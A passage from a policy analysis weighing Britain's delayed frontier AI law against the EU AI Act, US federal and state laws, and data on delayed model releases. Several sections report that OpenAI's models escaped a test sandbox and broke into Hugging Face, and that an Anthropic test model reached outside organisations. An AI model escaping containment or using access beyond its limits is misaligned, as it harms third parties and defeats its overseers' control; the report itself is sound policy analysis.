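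The preparations ran late. The Commission published its guidelines on 18 July 2025, fifteen days before the duties began. The Code of Practice, which turns the Act's broad duties into specific measures, also appeared that July. Outside experts, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, led the working groups that drafted it. The Code calls for independent evaluators, but a developer can skip them if its model is similar to one already considered safe, or if it cannot find qualified experts. The Code also gives developers two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten days for a death.

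Signing the Code is voluntary. Google and OpenAI agreed to sign, as CADE's *EU rules on general-purpose AI models now in effect* reported, while Meta refused, arguing that the rules would stifle innovation. The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* says that most of the relevant developers have signed and are carrying out the Code's measures. Meta is still bound by the Act, and any company that doesn't sign the Code has to show in some other way that it meets the same legal duties.

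This arrangement is stronger than the one Britain reportedly planned. CSIS found that the Seoul commitments contain no protection for whistleblowers and do not necessarily require incident reports. A British law that only made those commitments binding could have left out the two provisions through which a government would most likely learn that something had gone wrong inside a company.

For the first year, however, the EU's duties carried no fines or other penalties. The Commission held "technical compliance dialogues" with developers and probably learned a good deal from them. It is hard to say how much the companies changed as a result, because many of the Code's measures resemble what they were already doing.

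### The high-risk rules and the Digital Omnibus

Most of the Act's well-known troubles concern its rules for high-risk uses, which apply to a very large number of organisations, including employers, banks and makers of regulated products. Companies were waiting for harmonised standards, the technical specifications they can follow to show that they meet the Act's general requirements, but these were not ready. National governments were also late. They were due to tell the Commission by August 2025 which body would act as their single point of contact, but only eight member states had done so by March 2026, according to the Chinese business journalist 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*.

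In November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments called the Digital Omnibus. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the proposal tied the new start date for high-risk rules to the readiness of the standards, but set December 2027 as the latest date. The final version set fixed dates. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists them, along with a new ban.

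| Rules | Start date | Effect of the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Duties on developers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | None |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | None |
| Ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or non-consensual explicit images | 2 December 2026 | Added |
| High-risk uses, in general | 2 December 2027 | Moved from August 2026 |
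| High-risk AI built into regulated products | 2 August 2028 | Postponed |

The EU therefore delayed the part of the Act that Labour had never promised to copy, but kept the part that resembled the British bill on schedule. The model rules were easier to keep on schedule because the Commission alone enforces them, so it did not have to wait for 27 governments, and because they cover a small number of companies with large legal departments. A minister who cites the Omnibus as a reason to delay a frontier law is using evidence about a different kind of law.

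The Omnibus does support a more general caution. Firms that prepared early for August 2026 spent money sooner than they needed to, and some may have to redo the work when the standards arrive. In Pindyck's model, unrecoverable costs like these make waiting valuable. But the EU changed these dates within nine months of the Commission's proposal, which shows that legislators can correct an early law fairly quickly.

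### Enforcement since August 2026

On 2 August 2026 the Commission's AI Office, which supervises the model rules, gained the power to demand information, evaluate models and require safety measures. It can also restrict a model, order its withdrawal from the market, or fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The detailed procedures for accessing models and imposing fines took effect eight days later, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

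The office had few people to use these powers. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the office's evaluation unit had 36 staff. In June, Pisonero Hernández had reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that 40 of the office's 140 employees worked on AI safety. Lawfare cites a study by the policy group Pour Demain that recommended having at least 160 people by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models alone.

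The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that supervision had been very cooperative until then. He says the requests showed that the office now expected companies to have their documents ready. Developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions.

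In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic also reported that a model under test had gained access to three outside organisations. Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI incident from a company blog post. The duty to report serious incidents had applied for almost a year by then, but the Commission could not yet enforce it.

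Officials then became more forceful. On 11 September the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that developers should get their advanced models under control and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Both companies had supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, citing a Euronews report). The requests covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how people use the models.

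In November the Commission asked for more information. It wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). By 6 December it was reportedly preparing formal investigations that could begin that month or in January. Publicly, it confirmed only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

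The reported legal dispute concerns the Act's exemption for research, not the compute threshold. The legal definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Both incidents happened during testing, so some lawyers doubt that the Act applies to them.

In its guidelines, the Commission considers that a model's life begins with the main training run and that its developer must assess risks from then on. On this reading, a company that lets a model escape during a test may have breached a duty that already applied. But the guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the point. A court could reasonably accept the Commission's view for a later version of a model already on sale, but reject it for a model the developer had never released.

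We can't yet tell from four months of enforcement whether the Act makes AI safer, but legal powers have given the AI Office more leverage than AISI has. When the AI Office thought the documents OpenAI and Anthropic sent were inadequate, it could demand better ones and threaten a fine, whereas AISI could only have asked again.

### What Britain gained by waiting

Britain's delay gave it the chance Kiden described to learn from another legislator's mistakes, and most of the lessons came early. By the spring of 2025, the weaknesses of a fixed threshold and the possible fixes were clear. The guidelines, which came late, in July 2025, showed that a government should settle the practical details before duties begin. By November 2025, the Omnibus had shown the trouble with regulating thousands of organisations before the standards exist, but a narrow frontier bill would have avoided that problem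 anyway.

The problem with testing came to light later and may be the most useful thing Britain has learned. A British bill modelled on the EU's AI Act in 2025 could easily have copied its research exemption. Ministers now know that a law has to specify whether it covers a model still inside its developer's laboratory, where the two incidents began.

The government shows little sign of having used what it could have learned. It has published no draft with a better threshold or a clearer rule on testing, and Narayan was still objecting to static regulation in February 2026, although the EU's Act already let the Commission revise its threshold. Britain also had an advantage over the EU because AISI already employed specialists who could examine frontier models, while the AI Office had to build up its staff after the law passed. A British regulator with similar powers would have had expert help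 from the start.

Ministers could fairly reply that Britain has less leverage because, as Ritchie and colleagues note, it lacks the EU's power to shape markets. A company that accepts European rules to reach 27 countries might not accept British rules to reach one. But much of the work of complying would already be done. CSIS found that the EU's Code, the American state laws and the companies' own frameworks share a core of publishing a safety plan, assessing the risks of models and reducing them. A developer that has done this for the EU could do it for Britain at modest extra cost, if Britain's requirements were similar.

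The EU's AI Act may protect people in Britain without any action by Parliament. It applies to every developer that offers a model in the EU, wherever it is based, and developers often sell the same model in both markets. If the Act leads a company to fix a dangerous fault, British users benefit too, which makes the postponement less harmful. Britain benefits less from the information the Act produces, because incident reports, test results and notices of new models go to the Commission, which must keep them confidential. The Act gives the British government no right to see them.

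## Comparison with the United States: federal deregulation and binding state laws

Donald Trump returned to the presidency in January 2025, six months after the King's Speech, and began to remove federal controls on AI while the EU was putting its AI Act into effect. Defenders of the postponement say this made a British law unwise, because the US government might have retaliated against a country that regulated American companies, and those companies might have invested elsewhere. But California and New York both enacted binding laws on frontier models in 2025, and by the autumn of 2026 some of the largest developers were asking Congress for a binding federal law.

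### Federal policy since January 2025

Trump revoked Biden's Executive Order 14110 on his first day back in office. The order had required developers of the largest models to report their training runs and safety test results to the federal government, so the revocation ended the main federal reporting duty for frontier models.

In July 2025 the White House published America's AI Action Plan, which called for removing "red tape and onerous regulation". CSIS highlights two recommendations aimed at the states. Federal agencies would consider a state's AI rules when awarding AI funding, and the Federal Communications Commission would examine whether those rules interfered with its own work. Yet under the plan, the government would also be at the forefront of testing frontier models for national security risks. A British bill on testing and disclosure would have had the same aim, though the White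 House preferred voluntary means.

The White House and its allies in Congress also tried to stop the states from regulating AI. Congress can override state law on many subjects, a power American lawyers call pre-emption. In the summer of 2025 Republicans put a ten-year ban on state AI laws into a budget bill, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. They tried again that November, as Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. In December Trump signed an order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal funds. The following March the White House asked Congress for a light national law that would override the states' existing and future rules.

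The administration wavered in April 2026, when Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself. According to CSIS, the White House briefly considered having the government review the most capable models before release. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, spoke of a process in which developers would release models only "after they've been proven safe". The order Trump issued in June set up a voluntary scheme. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI also joined the companies that had agreed to let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, AISI's American counterpart, test their models before release.

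On 29 September, Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on "super intelligence" in which the companies promised internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino's (2026) *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu's (2026) *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* summarised its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." However, the White House was considering whether to make the accord binding (Open Magazine, *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*).

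Congress had many proposals by then but had passed none. In June the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan published a draft that would make large developers address and disclose catastrophic risks. In exchange, it would stop states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, members of both parties introduced a bill to let the Department of Homeland Security shut down AI systems capable of catastrophic harm (Law360, *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*). The Democrats then won both chambers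 in the November elections and will take control in January. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects this to make a federal standard and tougher oversight more likely.

A British minister in February 2025 therefore faced a US administration that opposed almost all AI regulation. By December 2026, that administration was considering binding rules itself and would soon face a less friendly Congress.

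### How far Washington shaped the British delay

The best-documented pressure is Vice-President JD Vance's speech at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, in which he complained of foreign governments "tightening the screws on US tech companies" and said that America would not accept it. The Law Gazette described the speech as clearly aimed at the EU but predicted that British ministers would take note. Vance singled out the EU's rules on online platforms and data protection, which do not deal with frontier models. Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign the summit's statement.

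On 24 February, two weeks after the speech, The Guardian's *UK delays plans to regulate AI* (2025) reported that ministers had delayed the bill as they sought to align with the Trump administration. A Labour source told the paper that the government did not want to make Britain less attractive to AI companies. Other publications repeated the story but added little evidence. TechRepublic's *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill to Appease Trump*, for example, relied on the Guardian's anonymous sources. It also quoted Chi Onwurah, who reasonably asked whether the bill's absence was a response to criticism from Vance and Elon Musk but offered no proof that it was.

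Computing's *Government delays new AI Bill for six months* reported that the bill would have required companies to provide their models to AISI for testing, which goes further than the two measures reported in September 2024. If that is right, the delay left AISI without a legal right to access that it now gets only with companies' consent.

The evidence for a link to trade is weaker. Queen Mary University of London's *The UK in the AI regulation debate* connects the delay to a wider effort to please Washington and avoid tariffs, but it bases this on explanations in the media. The government almost certainly feared tariffs in early 2025, but the claim that it traded the frontier AI bill for better treatment is an inference that no published document confirms.

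The delay also had domestic causes. By June 2025 the expected date had slipped again, perhaps to a King's Speech in May 2026, according to Centre Think Tank's *AI leadership requires legislation*. The Guardian attributed the new delay to ministers wanting a more "comprehensive" bill. In the same months the House of Lords was repeatedly trying to amend a separate data bill to make AI developers disclose their use of copyrighted work. American pressure can't be the whole explanation, because ministers who wanted only to please Washington would be unlikely to have planned a broader AI bill. Centre Think Tank, which favours legislation, still believed that uncertainty about American policy was making ministers more cautious.

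The Tech Prosperity Deal, which the two governments signed during Trump's state visit in September 2025, is further circumstantial evidence. This non-binding agreement covered AI, quantum computing and nuclear energy. It favoured "pro-innovation" AI policy and cooperation between AISI and its American counterpart, but contained no promise about a British AI bill. The British government had just signed it, so it had an obvious reason to avoid a quarrel over AI regulation.

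In December 2025, however, the United States suspended the deal. Press reports blamed American frustration over other trade disputes, including British food standards and the tax on large digital companies. Britain had no frontier AI law then, and still had none in 2026 when Washington restricted exports of Anthropic's models and the White House asked for models to be withheld from AISI. If ministers postponed the bill to protect Britain's technology relationship with the United States, they got less protection than they might have hoped for. We can't know whether a bill would have made relations worse.

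### What California and New York require

California's first attempt at a frontier AI law, SB 1047, would have put duties on developers and on companies that rent out computing power, and would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 after heavy opposition from the industry, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security.

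A year later Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, a narrower bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener. New York's legislature had passed its own bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, after negotiations had brought it closer to California's.

Both laws use thresholds of 10^26 FLOP and $500 million in annual revenue. They apply to more companies than CSIS's list of the largest models suggests, since Anthropic published a framework for complying with SB 53 before the law took effect.

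A covered company has to write and publish a safety framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. In SB 53 these are risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The company largely decides what the framework contains, but must then follow it. The law firm O'Melveny explains that California also requires companies to report regularly to the state's Office of Emergency Services on catastrophic risks from models they use internally. This is an advance on the EU's AI Act, whose coverage of models that never reach the market is in dispute.

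| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Deadline if there is an imminent threat to life | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No |
| Outside evaluation | Optional, but the company must disclose whether it used any | The same |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, rising to $3 million for repeat violations |

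The legislators made substantial concessions to pass these laws. An early version of RAISE would have banned the release of models that posed too high a risk. Both bills at some stage required outside evaluation, but the requirement was removed before they became law. Illinois's legislature has since approved a bill that makes outside evaluation compulsory, so the industry may accept stricter rules than those in California's compromise.

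SB 53's penalties are small. The maximum of $1 million per violation is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with revenue of $500 million, the smallest the law covers. The EU could fine the same company €15 million. For the largest developers, SB 53's maximum is trivial unless the state can prove many violations. Bad publicity and legal costs are probably stronger deterrents.

### Compliance and enforcement

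The first public dispute over SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's own framework required, as Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI denied breaking the law, and the dispute was partly about what the framework's wording meant. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, thought a violation would be especially embarrassing because, in his summary, the law only requires a company to adopt a safety plan of its choice, be honest about it and follow it until the company changes it.

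Johnston's description would also fit much of the British bill as the press reported it, so SB 53 is the closest thing to a trial of the bill's approach. The dispute shows one benefit, which is that a critic who catches a company ignoring its framework can now ask the Attorney General to act, whereas before 2026 the critic could only complain in public. The dispute also supports the Tony Blair Institute's warning that some voluntary commitments would be hard to turn into law, because a company that writes its own rules can write them vaguely.

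The Hugging Face incident exposed a larger weakness in SB 53, because OpenAI had no duty to report that its models had broken into another company. The law requires reports only of incidents that injure or kill someone or cause catastrophic harm, and it excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Even if a report had been required, it would have gone to the state, which does not have to tell the public. Wiener told KQED that the law was still strong but the work was not finished.

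California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, nevertheless opened a formal investigation into OpenAI in August and subpoenaed the company on 29 September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued OpenAI on 15 November. His office's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. Older consumer protection and public safety laws could support accusations like these, so the lawsuit is better evidence for the value of a determined prosecutor than for the value of SB 53.

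This record is a reason to lower estimates of what a minimal British law would have prevented, and another reason to doubt the 10% figure in the worked example. But SB 53 gives no state body a right to test models, so we can learn little from its record about the value of the compulsory access for AISI that Computing described.

### Federal pre-emption so far

The federal government has not pre-empted either state law. A president can direct federal lawyers to sue a state and attach conditions to some federal money, but an executive order does not repeal a state's law. The privacy group EPIC, which has opposed every federal move towards pre-emption since December 2025, makes this argument in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?* reports that the main court dispute has been over a Colorado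 law and that Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law by late October.

The Obernolte–Trahan draft is a more serious threat to the state laws, because both target model development and it would replace them with fairly similar federal duties. CSIS sees this as a sign that the states' approach is becoming the national one, and notes that the draft also includes a system of independent verification modelled on those in Virginia and Connecticut. If Congress passed something like it, American frontier developers would face a binding national law while Britain still had none.

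### Could Britain rely on American rules?

Britain gets some of the benefits of SB 53 without passing its own law, as it does with the EU's AI Act. For example, AISI's staff can read the safety frameworks that companies publish online.

If Britain relies on American state laws, foreign politicians will decide how much protection it gets. Congress could suspend those laws for reasons that have nothing to do with British interests. Only California's Attorney General can enforce SB 53's penalties, and the Attorney General has no duty to protect people in Britain. Companies also send their incident reports and assessments of internal risks to California's emergency office, so this confidential information stays abroad, as it does under the EU's Act.

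The two states also show that a narrow law was feasible. California went from a veto to a signed Act in twelve months, despite having far more AI investment to lose than Britain has. It also had far more power over the companies, because OpenAI, Anthropic and several of their competitors have their headquarters there. New York is more like Britain, as it is an important market but home to few frontier developers, though it can sue an American company in American courts, an advantage Britain lacks. However, several leading developers have offices in London, and a company that wants to sell to British banks and hospitals has good reason to obey British law.

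By the end of 2025, ministers had two working models for a short bill. The Hugging Face incident later showed where each needed changes, but adapting an existing statute would still have taken much less time than writing one from scratch.

### The companies ask for legislation

The fear of driving developers away was easier to defend in 2024, when much of the industry was fighting SB 1047, than in 2025. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 that September and had already published its own proposal for a transparency law that governments could apply "at the federal, state, or international level".

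In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that companies had to slow the improvement of their models so that work on preventing harm could keep up. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI supported the call, which Gibson (2026) covered in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*. On 30 November Amodei followed it with an outline for legislation. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out five elements:

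- risk assessments, which companies would have to carry out by law;
- testing and auditing by outsiders;
- evaluators who work inside the companies with much the same access as employees;
- a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, with a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help to build the next one;
- government power to control the pace of frontier development, including by blocking risky training.

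Amodei still opposes a general pause, which he considers neither feasible nor desirable. But these proposals are much more demanding than SB 53 or anything Labour is known to have planned.

The proposals had a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic, according to Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*. David Sacks, a technology investor who advises Trump on AI, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies were trying to write rules that would suit themselves and hold back rivals, as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). Sacks had already said that product liability, rather than official approval, should discipline developers, according to Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, he said that fear of AI was "becoming a panic".

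In October, Sacks made a more specific objection to a bill then circulating in Congress, which he said Anthropic had written. The bill set the threshold for frontier models at 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of California's figure. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes him predicting that the bill would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley". Experience with the EU's identical threshold gives his prediction some support, though a revenue test like California's would address his objection.

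Some on the left share the worry in Trump's circle about regulatory capture. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, thinks Trump was foolish to reject regulation but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. Others think Amodei is asking for too little. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and then try to negotiate an international slowdown with China.

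Ministers can't easily argue both that a frontier law would drive the leading AI companies out of Britain and that those companies are promoting such laws to achieve regulatory capture. A British law is unlikely to drive Anthropic and OpenAI away if they want regulation because it would hurt their smaller competitors. The smaller firms would have reason to leave, but an exemption based on revenue would protect most of them.

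The companies' support has limits. They mostly want a single American law, partly to avoid dealing with fifty different ones, and a separate British law would add to their paperwork. A chief executive may also support a law in an essay while the company's lobbyists work to weaken the text, and industry opposition did remove outside evaluation from RAISE. Meta refused to sign even the EU's voluntary Code, so Anthropic and OpenAI don't represent every developer. But in September OpenAI supported binding requirements specifically for Britain, where such a law would cover it. Ministers who still expect a narrow law to drive developers away should be able to say which developers would refuse which duties.

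## Release data: whether regulation keeps AI models out of Britain

Reynolds argued against a frontier AI law on the BBC on 6 December 2026. His main worry was that a legal step would be counterproductive if Britain "lost access to the frontier models" as a result, according to *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models* (Constantin, 2026). Companies' past releases offer a way to check whether they would withhold models in response to regulation. Four of the largest developers have launched hundreds of models since 2018, and some reached Britain late or never.

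### Reynolds's argument and Byrne's reply

Reynolds claimed that no country can restrain frontier AI alone, and that a country that tried might lose access to the models. Companies develop the best models first in the United States and then, after a lag, in China, and he said a law to slow them down was "not something any one country could pass". *UK Rejects New Law to Slow Frontier AI* (Faisal, 2026) reports that when the interviewer asked about forcing companies to submit their models for independent testing, he replied that the same argument about access applied. He considered rules with nobody to regulate as bad as having all the players and no rules.

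The first claim is convincing if the aim is to slow the worldwide race, but a testing duty would be closer to ordinary product-safety law. The day before, Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, had called for independent evaluation like that in aviation and drug development.

The government's own plans are also hard to reconcile with the claim. Smith (2026) reported in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that the clause ministers proposed in October for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would let them inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. According to ITPro's *Reports*, Narayan had also told Reuters that he would consider a law forcing companies to test models before deployment if it became necessary. If ministers think they can write such rules, their objection to a testing duty must rest on the second claim, about access.

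Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons committee behind *Guardrails for growth*, argues that Parliament can set the terms for AI sold in Britain. According to Mills's summary of his case in *UK AI Regulation Risks Cutting Britain Off Frontier Models* (2026), foreign companies want British customers, so Parliament can make access to them conditional, and it would have more leverage if it coordinated its conditions with the EU and other mid-sized powers.

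A company facing such a condition could meet it before launching anywhere, launch in Britain later than elsewhere, or stay out of Britain. Byrne expects companies to comply, while Reynolds fears they would stay away. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) points out that British organisations increasingly get advanced AI through software subscriptions and cloud services, so a condition on a few providers could affect many industries at once. That dependence would make a withdrawal very disruptive for Britain, but it would also increase the revenue providers lose by leaving.

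Byrne had asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, a similar question six days before Reynolds spoke. He asked whether the frontier companies would accept the government's new principles, which include checks by independent experts, possibly working inside the companies. Burnham answered that some people in the companies had told him "intervention is needed" (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). Such remarks don't commit anyone to accepting a particular law, so the companies' actions are better evidence.

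### How often models came late

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, published the most relevant study, *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, in the summer of 2026. It covers 375 releases of language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026, and compares each model's availability in the EU and the UK with its availability in the United States. A release counted as delayed if it came later than in the United States, and as a non-release if it never came. A model that its developer held back everywhere counted as neither.

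| | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Releases that came late or never | 11% (about 41) | 7% (about 26) |
| The same for Meta alone | About 26% | About 15% |
| Longest wait for the top-ranked model of the time | 71 days | None |
| Late or missing public releases, January to May 2026 | None | None |

About three releases a year therefore reached Britain late or never. The rate for the other three companies must have been below 7%, because Meta's was about twice the average. The percentages combine short delays with permanent absences, which matter much more, and count minor and major models equally.

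The ranking in the table partly corrects for this. It comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many ability tests into one score. Britain never had to wait for the model with the highest score. The EU waited 71 days for the web version of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus while that model ranked first. But European developers could use the model in their own software from the day of the American release, so the delay affected people who wanted the chatbot more than businesses building on the model.

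Delays also became less common. GovAI suggests this happened because the companies turned from research groups into commercial businesses, with legal departments and more reason to sell everywhere, and because regulators clarified how existing law applied to language models.

The absence of British delays in early 2026 is weaker evidence than it looks, because it covers only five months. At the dataset's average rate of about four releases a month, companies would have launched about 20 models in that time. If each had a 7% chance of coming late to Britain, the chance of seeing no delays would be nearly a quarter. The companies probably released more than 20 models, which makes luck a less likely explanation but does not rule it out.

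### Data protection and the AI Act

The dataset contains 68 delays and non-releases, roughly the sum of the British and European cases, so a model missing from both markets apparently counts twice. GovAI's researchers used public sources to judge the most likely main cause of each case, and tentatively attributed 56 of them (82%) to regulation. They attributed nine others to causes such as a shortage of computing power, limited language support or a product that was not ready.

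Reynolds is therefore right that regulation can keep models out of a country. But the regulation that did so was mostly data protection law, especially its rules on using personal data for training. Models that handle images, sound or live video had more trouble than text-only models, perhaps because photographs and recordings often identify people.

Britain kept data protection laws broadly similar to the EU's after Brexit, but a smaller share of releases came late or never in Britain. At the EU's rate, about 15 more would have been late or missing over the eight years. GovAI attributes the gap mainly to stricter enforcement in the EU and to European regulators' slowness in explaining how the rules applied. Language support may account for some of it too, since a model that works well in English can launch in Britain before its developer has prepared it for the rest of Europe. Even so, the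 comparison suggests that companies respond to how a regulator applies a law as well as to what the law requires.

The researchers found no strong evidence that the AI Act or any other regulation had delayed a release. Yet the AI Act and the Digital Markets Act, an EU law on the power of large platforms, are among the reasons technology companies most often give for launching products late in Europe, according to Markeviciute in *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*.

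However, the AI Act had little opportunity to cause delays during the study, because its rules for models applied for only the last ten months and were not yet enforceable. Figueiredo (2026) reports in *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe* that the researchers warned enforcement might create barriers later. Launches since August are a better test of Reynolds's argument than the dataset, because the Commission can now enforce the rules. The argument is much weaker if this autumn's new models reached European and American customers on the same day, while a run of delays in Europe would strengthen it.

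The attribution of causes is the least certain part of the study, which has not been formally peer reviewed. Outsiders rarely see how a company decides to postpone a launch, so they often have to rely on its public statements, and a company that dislikes a law has a reason to blame it for a delay actually caused by a lack of chips. The figure of 56 could therefore be too high, but it could also be too low, because other companies may have kept quiet about legal problems. The 7% and 11% are more reliable because it is easier to check whether a model was available than why.

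### What carries over to a testing duty

A British testing duty would impose different requirements on a company than data protection law does. A developer that trained a model on personal data unlawfully may have to change the training data or retrain the model, which can take months and cost a great deal. A testing duty would require the developer to give evaluators access and time, which may add little to the cost of a launch if the company already lets outsiders test its models.

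Whether British users would wait longer for a model depends largely on when testing starts. Suppose a law required 30 days of testing before a model went on sale in Britain. A company that submitted its model 30 days before the American launch could release it in both countries on the same day. If it submitted the model on the day of the American launch, British users would wait another 30 days. A rival that had planned ahead could use those 30 days to win British customers, so companies would have a reason to start testing early.

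The wait could be much longer if the regulator had the power to refuse a release. A developer can plan for a fixed testing period, but not for a dispute over whether its model is safe enough. The two measures that newspapers reported in 2024 did not include a power to refuse releases, so the access argument is weaker against that bill than against a licensing system. It is stronger against the committee's recent proposals, since *Guardrails for growth* lists the lack of a "power to stop" among the gaps in British law.

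Some of GovAI's findings apply to almost any new rule. Meta's record suggests that companies differ widely in how readily they launch under European rules, so ministers should ask each developer what it would do, not assume that all would leave. Clear guidance appears to reduce delays, which is a reason to publish the testing procedure well before the duty begins. A narrow duty would cover the most capable models, which companies have been keenest to sell in Britain.

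The release record is less useful for judging whether concerns about secrecy would keep models out of Britain. Data protection law doesn't require companies to submit unreleased frontier models to a foreign government's evaluators. Doing so could expose commercial secrets or dangerous abilities. Constantin reports that officials fear AISI could even lose the early access it now gets voluntarily if a new regulator is created. A company might also accept testing by AISI but reject the same tests from a body that could fine it.

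Markeviciute quotes John Lidiard, who co-wrote the study, as saying that policymakers should treat delayed access as a factor when they design AI rules. Delays are most dangerous in cybersecurity. Reynolds argued that Britain could lose the technology it needs to deal with AI's risks, and even a few weeks' delay could matter if attackers abroad were already using a model that British defenders could not. Parliament could reduce this danger by letting hospitals, banks and security agencies use a model for defence while the tests continued.

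### American export controls

Britain can also lose access to a model because of American law. GovAI reports that in 2026, US export controls, which restrict what companies may supply to foreigners, led Anthropic to withdraw Fable, which had been widely available, and the restricted model Mythos. GovAI concluded that American national security concerns may now be a greater barrier to European access than regulation.

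The case also shows a weakness in the reassuring figures for early 2026, which cover only public releases. Developers had begun to offer some of their most sensitive models only to users they chose, through "trusted-access" programmes. Besides Mythos, GovAI names GPT-5.5 Cyber and GPT Rosalind. If a company excludes a British hospital or laboratory, the exclusion doesn't show up as a delayed launch and is easy to miss. A country could therefore receive every public model on time and still lack the models that matter most for its security.

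Anthropic had a newer version, Mythos 5.1, by September, but access remained selective. Dacombe (2026), in *Britain can’t ban its way to AI power*, cites a Financial Times report that the company had not offered it to AISI, and that officials suspected AISI's early access now depended on the goodwill of the US government as well as the companies.

Byrne's argument works less well here. Britain can use market access to persuade a company that is free to comply or leave, but no condition it sets can make Anthropic supply a model that American law forbids it to export. Declining to legislate did not prevent the American export controls either.

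Reynolds's argument is harder to dismiss if the threat comes from Washington rather than from the companies. The US government has shown that it can cut off foreign users, and it objects to foreign rules on American technology firms. Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) mentions a US Embassy warning about rules that would burden those firms, and a presidential order against the "overseas extortion" of them. A British testing law might provoke US retaliation. We can't judge how likely that is from GovAI's data, because they mostly record commercial decisions made under data protection law.

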